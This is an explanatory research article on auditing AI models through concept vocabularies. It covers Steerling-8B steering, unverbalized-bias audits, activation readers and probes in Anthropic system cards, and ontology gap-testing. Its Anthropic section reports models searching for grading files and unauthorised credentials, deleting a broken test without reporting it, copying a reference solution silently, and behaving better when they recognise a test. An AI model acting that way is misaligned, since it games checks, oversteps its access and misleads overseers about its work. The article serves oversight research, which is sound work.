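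A model can also reach perfect coverage by definition, if it has no residual. When the researchers trained a smaller model this way, its concept contribution was 1.0, but its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%, so the residual evidently helped accuracy. According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), removing the residual from the finished 8-billion-parameter model had only a small effect on several tests. The two results are compatible because Steerling's training randomly blanked out some of the residual, which trained the model to work without it.

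The unknown concepts are the most direct evidence of what the supplied list lacked. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes unknown concepts for British spelling, typing errors, broken characters, numbers written as words, and "you" in six languages. Most of these concern how a text is written, which the tagging forms were less likely to capture than its subject.

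The company names an unknown concept by looking at the words that the concept makes most likely. This suits concepts tied to particular words. A tendency to agree with the user isn't tied to particular words, so it could be among the unknown concepts without anyone recognising it. A language model rated the unknown concepts about as clear as the known ones, at around 7 or 8 out of 10. On a measure calculated from Steerling's own representations, the unknown concepts were less coherent, mostly scoring 0.20 to 0.30, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for the known ones.

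### What suppression leaves behind

Most published tests of steering involve adding a concept. Madsen and colleagues tested this on 72 randomly chosen concepts, and Mistral gave each result two scores from 0 to 2, one for how strongly the concept appeared and one for how well the text read. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two average scores, which is low if either average is low.

| Steerling version and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
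|---|---|---|---|
| Main training, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Main training, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Main training, steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Further training, steering | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

After the main training, steering produced the concept more strongly than a prompt did but made the text worse. It also worked poorly for less frequent concepts, and roughly a third never became active at any strength. The researchers attributed this to the absence of injected concepts in the training. They added short training phases that rewarded the model for activating an injected concept and producing words typical of it. In an earlier test with 100 concepts and 20 prompts for each, *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) also found that steering brought out the chosen concept but somewhat reduced the quality of the text.

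Suppression matters more to someone trying to stop a behaviour. Suppose the word "lease" has a score of 9, with 3 points from a known concept for tenancy law, 1 from other known concepts, 4 from unknown concepts and 1 from the residual. Setting the tenancy concept to zero lowers the score to 6, as the explanation predicts, but 5 of those 6 points come from the unknown concepts and the residual.

An engineer editing an ordinary model would struggle to find out where the remaining 6 points came from. In Steerling, the engineer can calculate this for every word. (The edit must keep the residual at its old value, because the residual is whatever the other parts leave over and recalculating it would put the 3 points back.) The calculation gives the size of the remainder but not its meaning, so the engineer still has to find out whether any of the 5 points also represent tenancy law.

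Some might, because the training penalty that discourages overlap between the known and unknown parts detects only linear relationships, a limit it shares with the linear erasure methods discussed earlier. The measured overlap also rose from 1.55 to 2.86 when the researchers trained Steerling to follow instructions.

Missing labels could make the problem worse. During training, the target for the unknown part is *h* minus the directions of the concepts that the classifier labelled as present. If the classifier misses tenancy law in a passage, that content stays in the target, and the unknown part learns to represent it. The known part meanwhile learns to ignore it, because the concept loss treats every unlabelled concept as absent. Giving such a concept a probability of 0.9 adds 2.3 to the loss, compared with 0.1 for a probability of 0.1. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion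 Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) had described missing labels as unknown rather than negative, but its loss compared predictions with yes-or-no labels in the same way.

Ismail and colleagues tested an earlier version of the design for concept information left in the remainder. They trained probes to detect known concepts from the concept part and from the remainder, and the probes did better on the concept part at every model size. They reported only the difference between the two, which doesn't show how well the probes did on the remainder. If they scored 0.95 on the concept part and 0.85 on the remainder, the remainder would still reveal most of what an editor meant to remove.

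The 2026 paper describes a method for suppressing a concept but does not score how well it works. The method pushes the model's activity away from the concept, then lowers the scores of words that the concept makes more likely. It leaves other words alone because subtracting the concept's direction by itself raises the scores of unrelated words. Subtracting a concept for publishing, for example, made words such as "breakpoints" more likely. Nguyen illustrates suppression with a single prompt about a landlord who refuses to return a deposit.

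The only published rate comes from Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026). On prompts that invite harmful answers, on topics such as weapons or self-harm, the share of harmful answers fell from 80% to 29%. But the company combined suppression with a second technique, which overwrites the model's concept activity with the pattern for "I cannot help with that". That technique can block an answer without anyone knowing which concept caused it, so the result doesn't show how much suppression achieved on its own.

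Guide Labs also doesn't trace the remaining 29% to the known concepts, the unknown ones or the residual, though the design makes that possible. An auditor could take the prompts that still produce harmful answers, switch off one part at a time and see when the harm stops, while checking that the model still writes sensible text. Outsiders could try this because Guide Labs has released the weights and the code for running the model. It has not released the training code, so anyone who wanted to test whether the unknown part learns a concept deleted from the list would have to rebuild the training process.

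## Audits that begin from concepts a model proposed

Guide Labs could give Steerling a vocabulary because it trained the model. Auditors usually examine a finished model, so they need a list of concepts that might influence its decisions, and they can ask a language model to write one. They then change one listed concept at a time in the inputs and see whether the decisions change. Any concept the language model left out stays the same in both versions of every input, so the audit can't detect its influence.

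Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, used this method to look for "unverbalized biases", factors that systematically shift a model's decisions but that the model rarely cites in its written reasoning. "Bias" here covers any such shift, fair or unfair.

### How the audit gets its concepts

The researchers asked seven language models to act as recruiters, loan officers and admissions officers. The models gave yes-or-no decisions on 1,336 CVs for a software engineering job, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications.

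For each task, the researchers sorted the inputs into ten groups by similarity and gave three from each group to OpenAI's model o3, which did not see the tested models' answers. They asked o3 which concepts a biased or dishonest evaluator might pick up on, with special attention to protected attributes. Every concept needed two opposite sides, such as formal and casual writing. For each concept, o3 wrote instructions for adding it to an application and for removing it.

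GPT-4.1-mini followed those instructions to write pairs of applications meant to differ in only one concept. GPT-5.2 then rated up to 100 pairs per concept, and the researchers dropped any concept if fewer than 75% of its pairs isolated it well. They also dropped concepts that the tested model cited as a reason in more than 30% of its ordinary answers, because they were looking for hidden influences.

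| Concepts remaining | Hiring | Loans | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed by o3 | 260 | 256 | 131 |
| After removing duplicates | 257 | 191 | 108 |
| After the check on pairs | 90 | 152 | 79 |
| After dropping openly cited concepts (varies by model) | 67–82 | 66–99 | 10–17 |
| Reported as unverbalized biases (varies by model) | 1–6 | 1–4 | 0–4 |

The check on pairs is necessary, but it removes concepts that are hard to vary separately, and those concepts may still matter. In the pairs for one age concept, the older candidate also had a longer and more senior career. None of these pairs passed the check, so the concept went untested.

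Another limit is that o3 saw only 30 applications. If these were a random sample, a detail found in 1% of all applications would have only about a 26% chance of appearing among them. o3 could still propose a detail missing from the sample, but it would have to think of it without seeing an example.

### Counting changed decisions

Each tested model judged both versions of an application. The researchers looked for an effect with McNemar's test, which counts only the pairs in which the decision changed. If a concept has no effect, the decision should change about equally often in each direction.

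Suppose a model judges 1,000 pairs and approves only the formal version in 70 pairs and only the casual version in 30. The effect size is (70 − 30) / 1,000, or 4 percentage points. If tone made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 tries. Testing many concepts produces some false alarms, so the researchers divided the usual 5% threshold by the number of concepts tested. With 90 concepts, the threshold is about 1 in 1,800, and the probability in this example is below it.

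GPT-5-mini then read the model's reasoning in the pairs where the decision had changed. The researchers did not count the concept as an unverbalized bias if the model cited it in more than 30% of those pairs.

### The biases and their size

The audit reported 52 biases across the three tasks, with an average size of 3.4 percentage points. Five of the seven models favoured female candidates in hiring, and five favoured candidates with names or affiliations associated with Black Americans. In loan decisions, three models favoured fluent English over text with errors, by 2.1 to 4.8 points, and both Gemma models favoured a formal tone.

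The largest effect in loan decisions was in Claude Sonnet 4, which approved applicants described as belonging to an ethnic minority 6 points more often. In one pair, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, the model called the income implausible, suspected fraud and rejected him. When it described him as African American, the model called the same income strong and approved the loan. Across the pairs where this concept changed the decision, the model cited ethnicity only 1.7% of the time.

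For 17 of the 52 biases, the 95% confidence interval includes zero, so these results are less certain than the others. Arcuschin and colleagues calculated the intervals with a method for independent groups, which ignores the pairing, so the intervals are probably wider than necessary. They also warn that the direction of a bias may partly reflect other details in the applications.

In 2025, Karvonen and Marks had also found that gender and race were the main biases on the same CVs, using concepts they chose themselves. The match supports the testing method, but it is weaker evidence that o3 can find unexpected influences, because the prompt had steered it towards protected attributes. The findings on English fluency and formal tone are better evidence of that.

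### Concepts proposed by people

The researchers also replaced o3's proposals with their own. QwQ-32B had favoured CVs that mentioned fluent Spanish, although the job didn't require it. To find out whether models value languages in general, the researchers added French, German and Mandarin and tested four other models on 200 pairs per language. Spanish raised acceptance by an average of 4.4 points, compared with 2.4 for Mandarin, 1.0 for French and almost nothing for German. None of these effects passed the full test. Arcuschin and colleagues cautiously suggest that the models respond partly to an ethnic or cultural association. If so, o3 had found a real influence but described it incompletely as "Spanish language ability".

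They also carried concepts from one task to another. Fluent English raised acceptance in hiring by 21.5 points, about four times the largest bias reported for that task. The tested model cited it openly in 79% of its answers, so the audit would not count it. A concept can therefore strongly affect decisions and still be missing from the results.

In another check, the researchers instructed a Gemma model to apply a bias, either secretly or openly. The audit detected 34 of 40 secret biases and correctly excluded all 40 open ones. But the researchers chose the 20 concepts for this test from those the audit had already discovered, so the score provides little evidence about biases that o3 would fail to propose. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that such biases go untested and suggest adding proposals from experts.

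### Finding the concepts in the data

*ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) audits collections of labelled images using concepts that a sparse autoencoder finds and a language model then names. Choi and Lim trained the autoencoder on CLIP's representations of ImageNet photographs and had GPT-4o write a short description of each feature from the images that activated it most. The later steps use the features rather than the descriptions, so a bad description can mislead a reader but can't change which features the audit flags.

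For each class of image, the method separates features that help to identify the object from features of its surroundings. It blanks out the part of the image where a feature is active and measures how well CLIP still matches the image to the class. It then repeats the measurement with only that part visible. The alignment score is the average of two ratios:

A = ½ × (score for the full image / score without the feature + score with only the feature / score for the full image)

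Suppose a photograph of a sea turtle on a beach scores 0.30. The score is 0.15 without the shell and 0.27 with only the shell, so the shell's alignment is ½ × (0.30/0.15 + 0.27/0.30), or 1.45. Removing the sand leaves the score at 0.30, and the sand alone scores 0.15, so the sand's alignment is 0.75. The method treats features whose alignment is well above the class average as part of the object. It flags the remaining features as biases if they are unusually active in images of the class.

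On two collections with known biases, the method retrieved the correct images every time. On a third, harder collection, it was right 73% to 74% of the time, compared with 60% to 67% for the best earlier method. It also found associations that nobody had annotated. In ImageNet, mannequins often appeared with necklaces, and about 75% of leatherback turtles were on beaches.

Choi and Lim say their concepts are limited to what CLIP represents, and their results were weaker for emotions and textures. The method also uses CLIP to determine which features belong to the object. If CLIP itself relied on sand to recognise turtles, removing the sand would lower the score, and the method might count sand as part of the turtle.

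A skewed collection also doesn't prove that a model trained on it relies on the skew. Choi and Lim found that 34 image classifiers tended to be less accurate on images that lacked the usual features of the object and its surroundings, but those images may be harder to classify for other reasons. Arcuschin and colleagues' paired applications give more direct evidence that a concept changes a model's decisions.

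### Named concepts in Anthropic's safety assessments

Developers can also look for concepts inside their own models. In April 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described several such checks in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. (A system card reports on a model's abilities and risks.)

Anthropic chose a list of concerns in advance, including deception, unsafe behaviour, distress, evaluation awareness (recognising a test) and reward hacking (earning reward without doing the task as intended). An automated pipeline wrote contrasting examples to find autoencoder features that matched each concern, and researchers added features they had noticed while reading transcripts. The system then flagged training transcripts in which any of these features was unusually active. A Claude model grouped and filtered the flagged transcripts, and people reviewed the most worrying ones.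 In one transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched for files containing the grading criteria.

Researchers derived emotion directions from stories about characters who felt each emotion. They then took transcripts that ended in a destructive action, such as deleting files without permission, and had an earlier version of the model continue from just before that action. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made destructive actions more likely, while steering towards frustration or paranoia made them less so. Anthropic found this somewhat unexpected, and suspects that negative emotions make the model stop and think. An auditor who had listed only negative emotions as warning signs would have missed the positive ones that made destructive actions more likely.

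Feature names were also a poor guide to the effect of an edit. Suppressing a feature for "unsafe and risky code" stopped the model from searching for login credentials it had not been given. Strengthening the feature also reduced the searching, because the model began to refuse the task.

In a different episode, Anthropic told the model to fix failing tests without changing the test files. The model deleted a file containing another test that its fix had broken, and didn't mention this in its report. A free-text activation reader produced descriptions about grading on roughly 10% of the tokens. Autoencoder features indicated rule-breaking, but researchers found none for awareness of a grader. They suspect the autoencoder was too small to have learned one.

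This is the closest example in the system card of a documented omission, but it isn't conclusive. The model's instructions had said that most of its reward would come from passing the tests, so the reader may have partly reflected that text. Anthropic also didn't test whether awareness of a grader influenced the deletion.

Anthropic investigated the question further in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Researchers ran the activation reader on 50 random tokens from each coding transcript, and a Claude model judged whether the descriptions showed awareness of a grader. Probes based on prompts about being graded gave broadly similar results. Sparse autoencoders again failed to measure the concept. Anthropic suggests that either the features did not exist or its method of interpreting them was inadequate. The first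 would be an omission and the second a labelling failure.

When the researchers then suppressed directions for grader awareness, the model less often drew attention to its good conduct or announced that it was following instructions, and it received less reward for its behaviour. The content of its solutions changed little. These experiments used another version of the model, but they show that grader awareness affected how the model presented its work.

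### Fixed lists and activation readers

An activation reader can describe a concept that researchers did not list in advance. For example, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the reader's descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues followed this lead and found faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with answers still in the original language. These examples gave them evidence independent of the reader.

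Auditors still choose where to use the reader and what to look for. For Mythos 5, Anthropic trained probes for a fixed list of concerns and ran them on every transcript during most of the later training. A Claude model then used the reader on worrying transcripts, most of which the probes had flagged, and looked for conflicts between Mythos 5's internal activity and its stated reasoning. A transcript that no probe or other check had flagged would not normally reach this stage.

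Probes from a fixed list can sometimes catch behavior that their names don't describe. A probe for "feeling bored" flagged an episode in which the model copied from a reference solution without telling the user. Nobody would have chosen that probe to find copied solutions, so it would be unwise to rely on such luck.

The chance of finding a concept also depends on how many tokens are sampled. If a concept appears in 10% of a transcript's tokens, a random sample of 50 will almost certainly include at least one of them. If it appears in 1%, the chance is about 39%. Anthropic used 300 tokens when measuring evaluation awareness, which would raise the chance to about 95%, assuming the reader always mentions the concept when it is present.

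The reader's training sets further limits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained theirs on activations from one layer, recorded on text similar to ordinary training data. Its descriptions allowed a second model to account for 60% to 80% of the variation in those activations, so they could have missed a concept. An auditor can ask an activation oracle any question directly, but researchers can train oracles only on questions with known answers, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue makes the training narrow. An oracle's answer may be unreliable if the question is unlike those it was trained on.

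Readers' descriptions also contain invented details, though they usually get the theme right. Claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Anthropic cautions that a description shows only that the model associates its situation with a concept, not that it is reasoning about the concept or acting on it.

### What a finding or a blank result is worth

A positive result from paired applications shows that a particular change in the text altered a model's decisions on that task. A feature, or a reader such as a probe, shows at most that a concept is present. Changing the concept's strength can show whether it affects the model's behaviour. For example, when Anthropic suppressed directions for evaluation awareness in an early version of Mythos Preview, the model became moderately more likely to misbehave, mostly by cooperating with misuse. Its good behaviour in tests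 therefore depended partly on recognising that they were tests.

Without such an experiment, researchers can check whether a measurement varies as expected. Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that Anthropic's reader flagged evaluation awareness on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark but in under 1% of real user traffic. This is reasonable evidence that the reader detects something related to testing. But for Mythos 5, Anthropic found that probes, the reader and direct questions to the model often gave different results for evaluation awareness. These methods may capture different aspects of the concept, or some of them may be unreliable. So even for a listed concept, a negative result from one method is not strong evidence that the concept is absent.

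Blank results in Arcuschin and colleagues' tables can be hard to interpret because "n.s." can mean either that a concept had no significant effect or that o3 never proposed it for that model. Grok 4.1 Fast has no reported biases in admissions, mainly because it openly cited 87% of the concepts and the researchers dropped those before testing their effects. Small biases are also easy to miss. With 1,600 pairs and a typical threshold, the test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 4.6 points. When the researchers repeated the loan audit five times on one model, they found a bias towards minority applicants only twice.

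An auditor can learn much less from a blank result than from a finding, as an invented example shows. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain factor influences a model. If it does, there is a 50% chance that the supplying model proposes it, a 70% chance that it then passes the filters and an 80% chance that the test then detects it. The audit would therefore report a real influence 28% of the time. Suppose it would also report an influence 1% of the time when there is none. A finding would then raise the auditor's estimate from 20% to about 88%, while a blank result would lower it only to about 15%.

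If the audit reports the factor, the probability that the influence is real rises from 20% to about 88%. If the audit reports nothing, the probability falls only to about 15%. Even a test that never missed a real influence would lower it only to about 14%, because the supplying model would leave the factor out half the time.

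## Testing a vocabulary for gaps with methods from ontology evaluation

Computer scientists were checking lists of concepts for gaps long before language models began to write them. In computer science, an ontology is an explicit account of the kinds of thing in a domain and the relations between them. A hospital's ontology might state that a surgeon is a kind of doctor and that a ward is part of a hospital. Most concept vocabularies state few relations or none, but many of the same tests apply to them.

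Gruber (1993) pointed out in *Toward Principles for the Design of Ontologies Used for Knowledge Sharing* that programs committed to a common ontology will use its terms consistently, but need not be able to answer every question those terms can express. A missing concept causes a more basic problem, because nobody can use the ontology to ask questions that require it.

All the tests use the same invented example. A language model has written eight concepts for monitoring an assistant that answers emails for an online shop: complaint, refund request, late delivery, damaged item, discount, angry tone, customer and person. The model has filed "person" under "customer". When a customer threatens to post a bad review, the assistant approves refunds it should refuse. The shop doesn't know about this fault, and no concept on the list covers threats.

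### Five tests of one short list

A competency question is a question that an ontology must be able to answer. Grüninger and Fox (1995), in *The Role of Competency Questions in Enterprise Engineering*, used such questions for TOVE, a University of Toronto project that modelled how businesses work. One example is what would happen to orders if the company bought another machine. Grüninger and Fox required proof that the ontology could represent each question and find all the correct answers and no others. In the TOVE project's *Enterprise Modelling Methodology*, the informal questions come before the choice of terms, so they determine what the ontology has to cover.

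The shop's list can express "Which complaints concerned damaged items?" but not "Did the assistant approve any refunds because of a threat?" The second question exposes the omission, provided someone thinks to ask it, as staff who have dealt with such customers probably would. The test must also check that the answers are correct. If the variable named "damaged item" actually responds to any mention of packaging, the first question will get wrong answers, and the auditor needs emails with known answers to notice.

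Another method compares the list with a trusted reference list. *A Survey of Ontology Evaluation Techniques* (Brank, Grobelnik and Mladenić, 2005) describes the two usual scores. Precision is the share of the list's entries that also appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's entries that also appear on the list. If the list has eight concepts, the shop's complaints team writes a reference of ten, and six match, precision is 6/8, or 75%, and recall is 6/10, or 60%. The four unmatched concepts in the team's reference may be omissions from the list, and "threat" may be among them.

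The scores depend on how the auditor matches names. Brank and colleagues describe one method that compares spelling, which would put "threat" close to "treat" and "late delivery" far from "overdue parcel". The reference can also be wrong. Brewster, Alani and colleagues (2004) object in *Data Driven Ontology Evaluation* that there is no definite set of knowledge an ontology ought to contain, because people can interpret the same facts differently. A reference that another language model wrote could easily lack threats too.

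*CQ4OE* (2026), a benchmark for ontologies built by language models, combines reference lists with competency questions. It links 99 questions to the terms they require, and 118 questions from six ontologies to the logical statements they require. Its software can trace each missing term to the questions that need it, which is more useful to an auditor than an overall score. The paper warns that existing reference ontologies often fit their own questions poorly and rarely specify which terms a question needs. It also notes that language models now write competency questions as well as ontologies. A model that leaves threats out of the list may also leave them out of the questions.

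Brewster and colleagues proposed comparing an ontology with a body of text from its domain and counting the terms that appear in only one of the two. They collected 41 texts about artists and scored five ontologies for similarity to them. The ontology built to describe artists scored highest, at 0.052, and one about science scored lowest, at 0.022. The order makes sense, but with scores this low, it is unclear whether even the best ontology covers the subject adequately.

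On the shop's emails, this test would quickly find a frequent topic missing from the list, such as vouchers. It could easily miss threats, which are rare and have no fixed wording. For example, "I'd hate to have to mention this online" contains no word that marks it as a threat. Brewster and colleagues also added broader terms from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, so that related words could match. This helps with synonyms but can hide gaps, because a missing concept such as "courier" might count as covered by "person".

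An auditor can also use the ontology in a task and judge the results. Brank and colleagues describe a 2004 test by Porzel and Malaka, in which a speech recogniser used an ontology to decide how closely two concepts were related, and the results were judged against people's interpretations of the sentences. Brank and colleagues point out that a result from one task is hard to generalise, and that the ontology may be only a small part of the application. *Exploiting Users' Feedbacks* suggests that developers often skip this kind of test because they can't easily tell which outputs depend on the ontology.

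Suppose the auditor uses the eight concepts to predict when the assistant will approve a refund, and every prediction is right except in the 20 emails out of 1,000 that contain a threat. The list scores 98%. A list that included "threat" would score at most two points more, which an auditor choosing between lists could reasonably ignore. As in the earlier example of the two cues, the errors are far more informative than the score, because all 20 come from emails that contain a threat.

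*Evaluating Ontological Decisions with OntoClean* (Guarino and Welty, 2002) explains OntoClean, a method for checking whether the categories make logical sense. A property is rigid if nothing that has it could exist without it. Being a person is rigid, because nobody can stop being a person and still exist. Being a student is anti-rigid, because every student could stop being one. An anti-rigid category can't sit above a rigid one, because if "person" came under "student", every person would necessarily be a student. The shop's list breaks this rule by placing "person" under "customer". An engineer who suppressed "customer" and everything filed under it would also suppress couriers and the shop's own staff.

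Guarino and Welty also ask what makes two things the same thing. One earlier proposal classified "time interval" as a kind of "time duration". But one to two o'clock on Tuesday and two to three on Wednesday are different intervals with the same duration, one hour, so an interval has a duration but isn't a kind of duration. The same check can expose merged concepts. If a customer sends three emails about one broken kettle, the shop has received either one complaint or three, depending on whether "complaint" means a grievance or a message. Guarino and Welty also check for unity, which means checking whether the members of a category are wholes. An ocean is a whole and an amount of water isn't, so oceans consist of water but are not a kind of water.

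None of this helps find missing concepts. If the auditor deleted "damaged item" from the list, every remaining link would still be logically sound. According to Brank and colleagues, OntoClean also needs a trained expert to tag each concept as rigid or not before software can look for contradictions.

The table compares the five tests on the faults described at the start.

| Test | Omission | Mislabel | Wrong level of detail | Merged concepts | Skewed coverage |
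|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competency questions | If a question needs the concept | If the answers are known | If a question needs the distinction | If a question needs the distinction | If the questions cover all areas |
| Reference list | If the reference has the concept | No | If matching is strict | If the reference separates them | Relative to the reference |
| Text coverage | If the concept has typical words | No | Sometimes | Rarely | Yes, by topic |
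| Task performance | If it changes enough results | If it changes enough results | If it changes enough results | If it changes enough results | Only within the task |
| OntoClean | No | No | No | Often | No |

### Estimating what nobody listed

Every test that can find an omission needs a question, reference, text or task that contains the missing concept. But statisticians can estimate how many things nobody has seen from how often people see the others. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) traces the idea to Fisher, Corbet and Williams, who used counts of rare species to learn about the unseen part of an animal population. In 1976, Efron and Thisted treated Shakespeare's works as a sample and concluded that he knew at least 35,000 words that don't appear in them.

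With two lists, the simplest version is capture–recapture, the method that estimated the passages two labellers had both missed. Suppose one supplying model lists 120 concepts, another lists 100, and 60 appear on both lists. The second model found 60 of the first one's 120, or half. If it found half of all the relevant concepts, its 100 concepts are half of the total, so

total = (120 × 100) / 60 = 200

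The two lists together contain 120 + 100 − 60 = 160 different concepts, which leaves about 40 that neither model listed.

The estimate assumes that the models work independently and that every concept is equally easy to list. Language models often share errors, so they probably also miss some of the same concepts. If there were another 100 concepts that neither model would propose, their lists would not change and the estimate would still be 200.

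The estimate can be badly wrong even without a complete blind spot. Suppose there are 400 relevant concepts, 80 of them obvious and 320 obscure.

| | Number | First model lists | Second model lists | Both list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious concepts | 80 | 72 | 60 | 54 |
| Obscure concepts | 320 | 48 | 40 | 6 |
| Total | 400 | 120 | 100 | 60 |

The totals are the same as before, so an auditor would again estimate that 40 concepts are missing, when the true number is 240. Within each row the models are independent, so separate estimates for the two rows would give the right answers, 80 and 320. But the auditor would have to know which concepts were obscure, and might try sorting them by how often they occur in the text. The estimate can also be too high, for example if one supplier specialises in medicine and the other in law, because their lists will overlap very little.

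More lists help up to a point. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which applies these methods to deaths in the Gaza conflict, explains that a statistical model can allow for links between some lists when there are several. The model must still assume that no further interaction involves all the lists at once. If every language model learned from web text with the same gap, that gap could well violate this assumption, so a list from a third language model is less useful than one from a different kind of source, such as complaints staff or an autoencoder.

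The auditor also has to decide which concepts count as the same. Here are the estimates for the original two lists under three matching rules.

| Matching rule | Concepts in common | Estimated total | Different concepts listed | Estimated missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording only | 40 | 300 | 180 | 120 |
| Clear synonyms | 60 | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| Loosely related names | 80 | 150 | 140 | 10 |

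The level of detail matters in the same way. Suppose 20 of the first model's concepts are narrow versions of five broad ones that only the second model listed, as six shapes of foot in the robot benchmark were narrow versions of "pointy feet" and "flat feet". If the auditor replaces the 20 with the five, the first list shrinks to 105 and the overlap grows to 65. The estimated total is then about 162, with about 22 missing. Neither way of counting is wrong, because people can divide concepts as finely as they like, unlike animals, which come as separate individuals. An estimate therefore means little unless the auditor states the level of detail.

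An auditor with only one supplier can run it many times and look at how often each concept comes up. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) does something similar with a formula that Chao published in 1984, which puts the number of unseen items at

f<sub>1</sub>² / (2f<sub>2</sub>)

or more, where f<sub>1</sub> is the number of items seen exactly once and f<sub>2</sub> the number seen exactly twice. (The paper prints this as the total, but in Chao's formula it is added to the number already seen.) If 30 concepts turn up once and 15 turn up twice, at least 900/30, or 30, remain unseen. However, a model that repeats the same list every time produces no rare concepts at all, and so gives no sign that anything is missing, however poor the list.

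The paper also estimates how much value the unseen items would add, by plotting how much the known ones add and extending the curve. For a vocabulary, the value could be accuracy at predicting the inspected model's behaviour. The estimate would help in deciding whether to keep searching, but extending the curve can't predict the effect of a single concept without which all the others are useless, like the last one in the odd-or-even example. The paper says its estimates apply only to the sampling process that produced them, and not to items that no such process could find.

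### How current projects look for gaps

*VIGOR* is a benchmark that tests whether models that read images look at the right part of a picture when they mention something in it. To build its vocabulary, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) collected 21,352 candidate concepts from existing image collections and captions. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged whether each was a well-formed term, visible in a photograph, a single concept and neither too broad nor too narrow. A concept stayed if at least two of the three models accepted it. GPT-5.4 alone then removed duplicates and inconsistencies, leaving 3,011 concepts, or 14% of the candidates.

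Voting protects concepts from one model's mistakes. If each of the three models wrongly rejected 10% of valid concepts, independently of the others, a majority vote would reject only 2.8% of them. If all three rejected the same concepts, the loss would stay at 10%. The vote also removes every valid concept that only one model accepts.

The wording of the criteria also matters. Chen and colleagues give "happy" as an example of a non-visual concept that the filter removes, but they told the models in their prompt that "happy" passes because facial expressions are visible. The filter rejected 18,341 candidates in all, and reading a random sample of them would be a quick check. If a sample of 300 contained no valid concepts, the share of valid concepts among all the rejected candidates would probably be below 1%, but about 180 could still have been lost.

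The project's search for missing concepts uses GPT-5.4 to look in each image for visible things that the existing annotations lack. The model may choose only from the 3,011 concepts in the vocabulary, so the search can add missing labels to an image but can't reveal gaps in the vocabulary. Chen and colleagues then kept the 1,000 images with the most concepts, which favours images the vocabulary already describes well. They say the vocabulary isn't exhaustive and may lack rare objects and specialist or culture-dependent concepts.

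A search that starts from the inspected model can avoid part of this problem. Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024), in *Explain via Any Concept*, train an image classifier whose features line up with CLIP's, so that CLIP's representation of any phrase is also a direction in the classifier. They then rebuild the classifier's weights for each class from the phrases a user supplies:

R = v − (a<sub>1</sub>t<sub>1</sub> + … + a<sub>k</sub>t<sub>k</sub>)

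Here v holds the weights for one class, each t is a phrase's direction, each a is the best-fitting amount of that direction, and R is the residual. If R is large, the classifier uses something the user didn't list. The method searches a larger collection of phrases for the one whose direction is closest to R, subtracts the best-fitting amount of it from R, and repeats until R is small.

A large residual, like the wrong predictions in the shop's task test, shows that something is missing before anyone has a name for it, but naming it is harder. Tan and colleagues suggest taking the bigger collection from ConceptNet or asking a language model to write it, so the method can't suggest a concept that the collection lacks. The closest phrase may also be a poor fit. If its cosine with R is 0.3, subtracting it removes only 9% of R's squared length. With enough phrases, the method can rebuild almost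 any set of weights, whether or not the phrases mean anything for the task. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that countless combinations would work and that most would make no sense to a person. A user can test a suggestion such as "sky" by removing its direction from the classifier and seeing how far accuracy falls.

Researchers who analyse interviews have a direct measure of omission. In *Parallel LLM Reasoning for Bias-Resilient, Robust Conceptual Abstraction*, Adeseye, Isoaho and Adeseye (2026) define it as

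omission error = 1 − (reference concepts that the model found / all reference concepts)

which is 1 minus recall. Their reference came from two researchers who independently coded interviews with 82 people about privacy at work, reached a kappa of 0.84 on which themes were present, and then settled their differences. Six language models analysed the same transcripts in three ways.

| How the model read the transcripts | Reference concepts omitted, across the six models |
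|---|---|
| Each transcript whole | 22.8–36.8% |
| In sections, with earlier results carried forward | 13.6–23.5% |
| In sections, each read separately | 3.7–5.9% |

Reading the sections separately reduced omissions far more than using a larger model did. Adeseye and colleagues think that early themes otherwise crowd out later ones. A supplying model that reads examples in one long prompt may lose concepts for the same reason, and giving it the examples in separate batches would be an easy remedy. The figures don't count themes that both researchers missed, but because the two initially worked independently, their original lists could also be used to estimate the number of such themes by capture–recapture.

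A vocabulary can also help find gaps in tests. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) measures how strongly each autoencoder feature responds to the questions in a benchmark, relative to the average feature. It labels a concept as missing from a set of benchmarks if the concept's average score is below about 0.007, where 1 is typical coverage. It calls the lowest-scoring tenth of the remaining concepts underrepresented, so it will report some however good the benchmarks are. The shop's auditor could use this method to check whether a set of test emails is too narrow, but only for concepts that the autoencoder has learned.

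### A proposed audit

The proposed sequence below combines these methods with the experiments described earlier. Researchers have tried most of the parts separately, but none of the projects discussed here has run them together on one vocabulary.

| Step | What the auditor does | Where researchers have tried it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writes competency questions and behavioural tests before seeing the list | The TOVE project wrote its questions before choosing terms |
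| 2 | Collects lists from independent suppliers and estimates how many concepts all of them missed | Estimates of this kind exist for species, words and samples from language models |
| 3 | Checks the merged list against text and OntoClean's rules, and reads a sample of what the filters rejected | Ontology engineers use both checks; the sampling is new here |
| 4 | Hides known concepts from the people looking for gaps, and counts how many they recover | Marcou and colleagues deleted concepts to test models, but not to test auditors |
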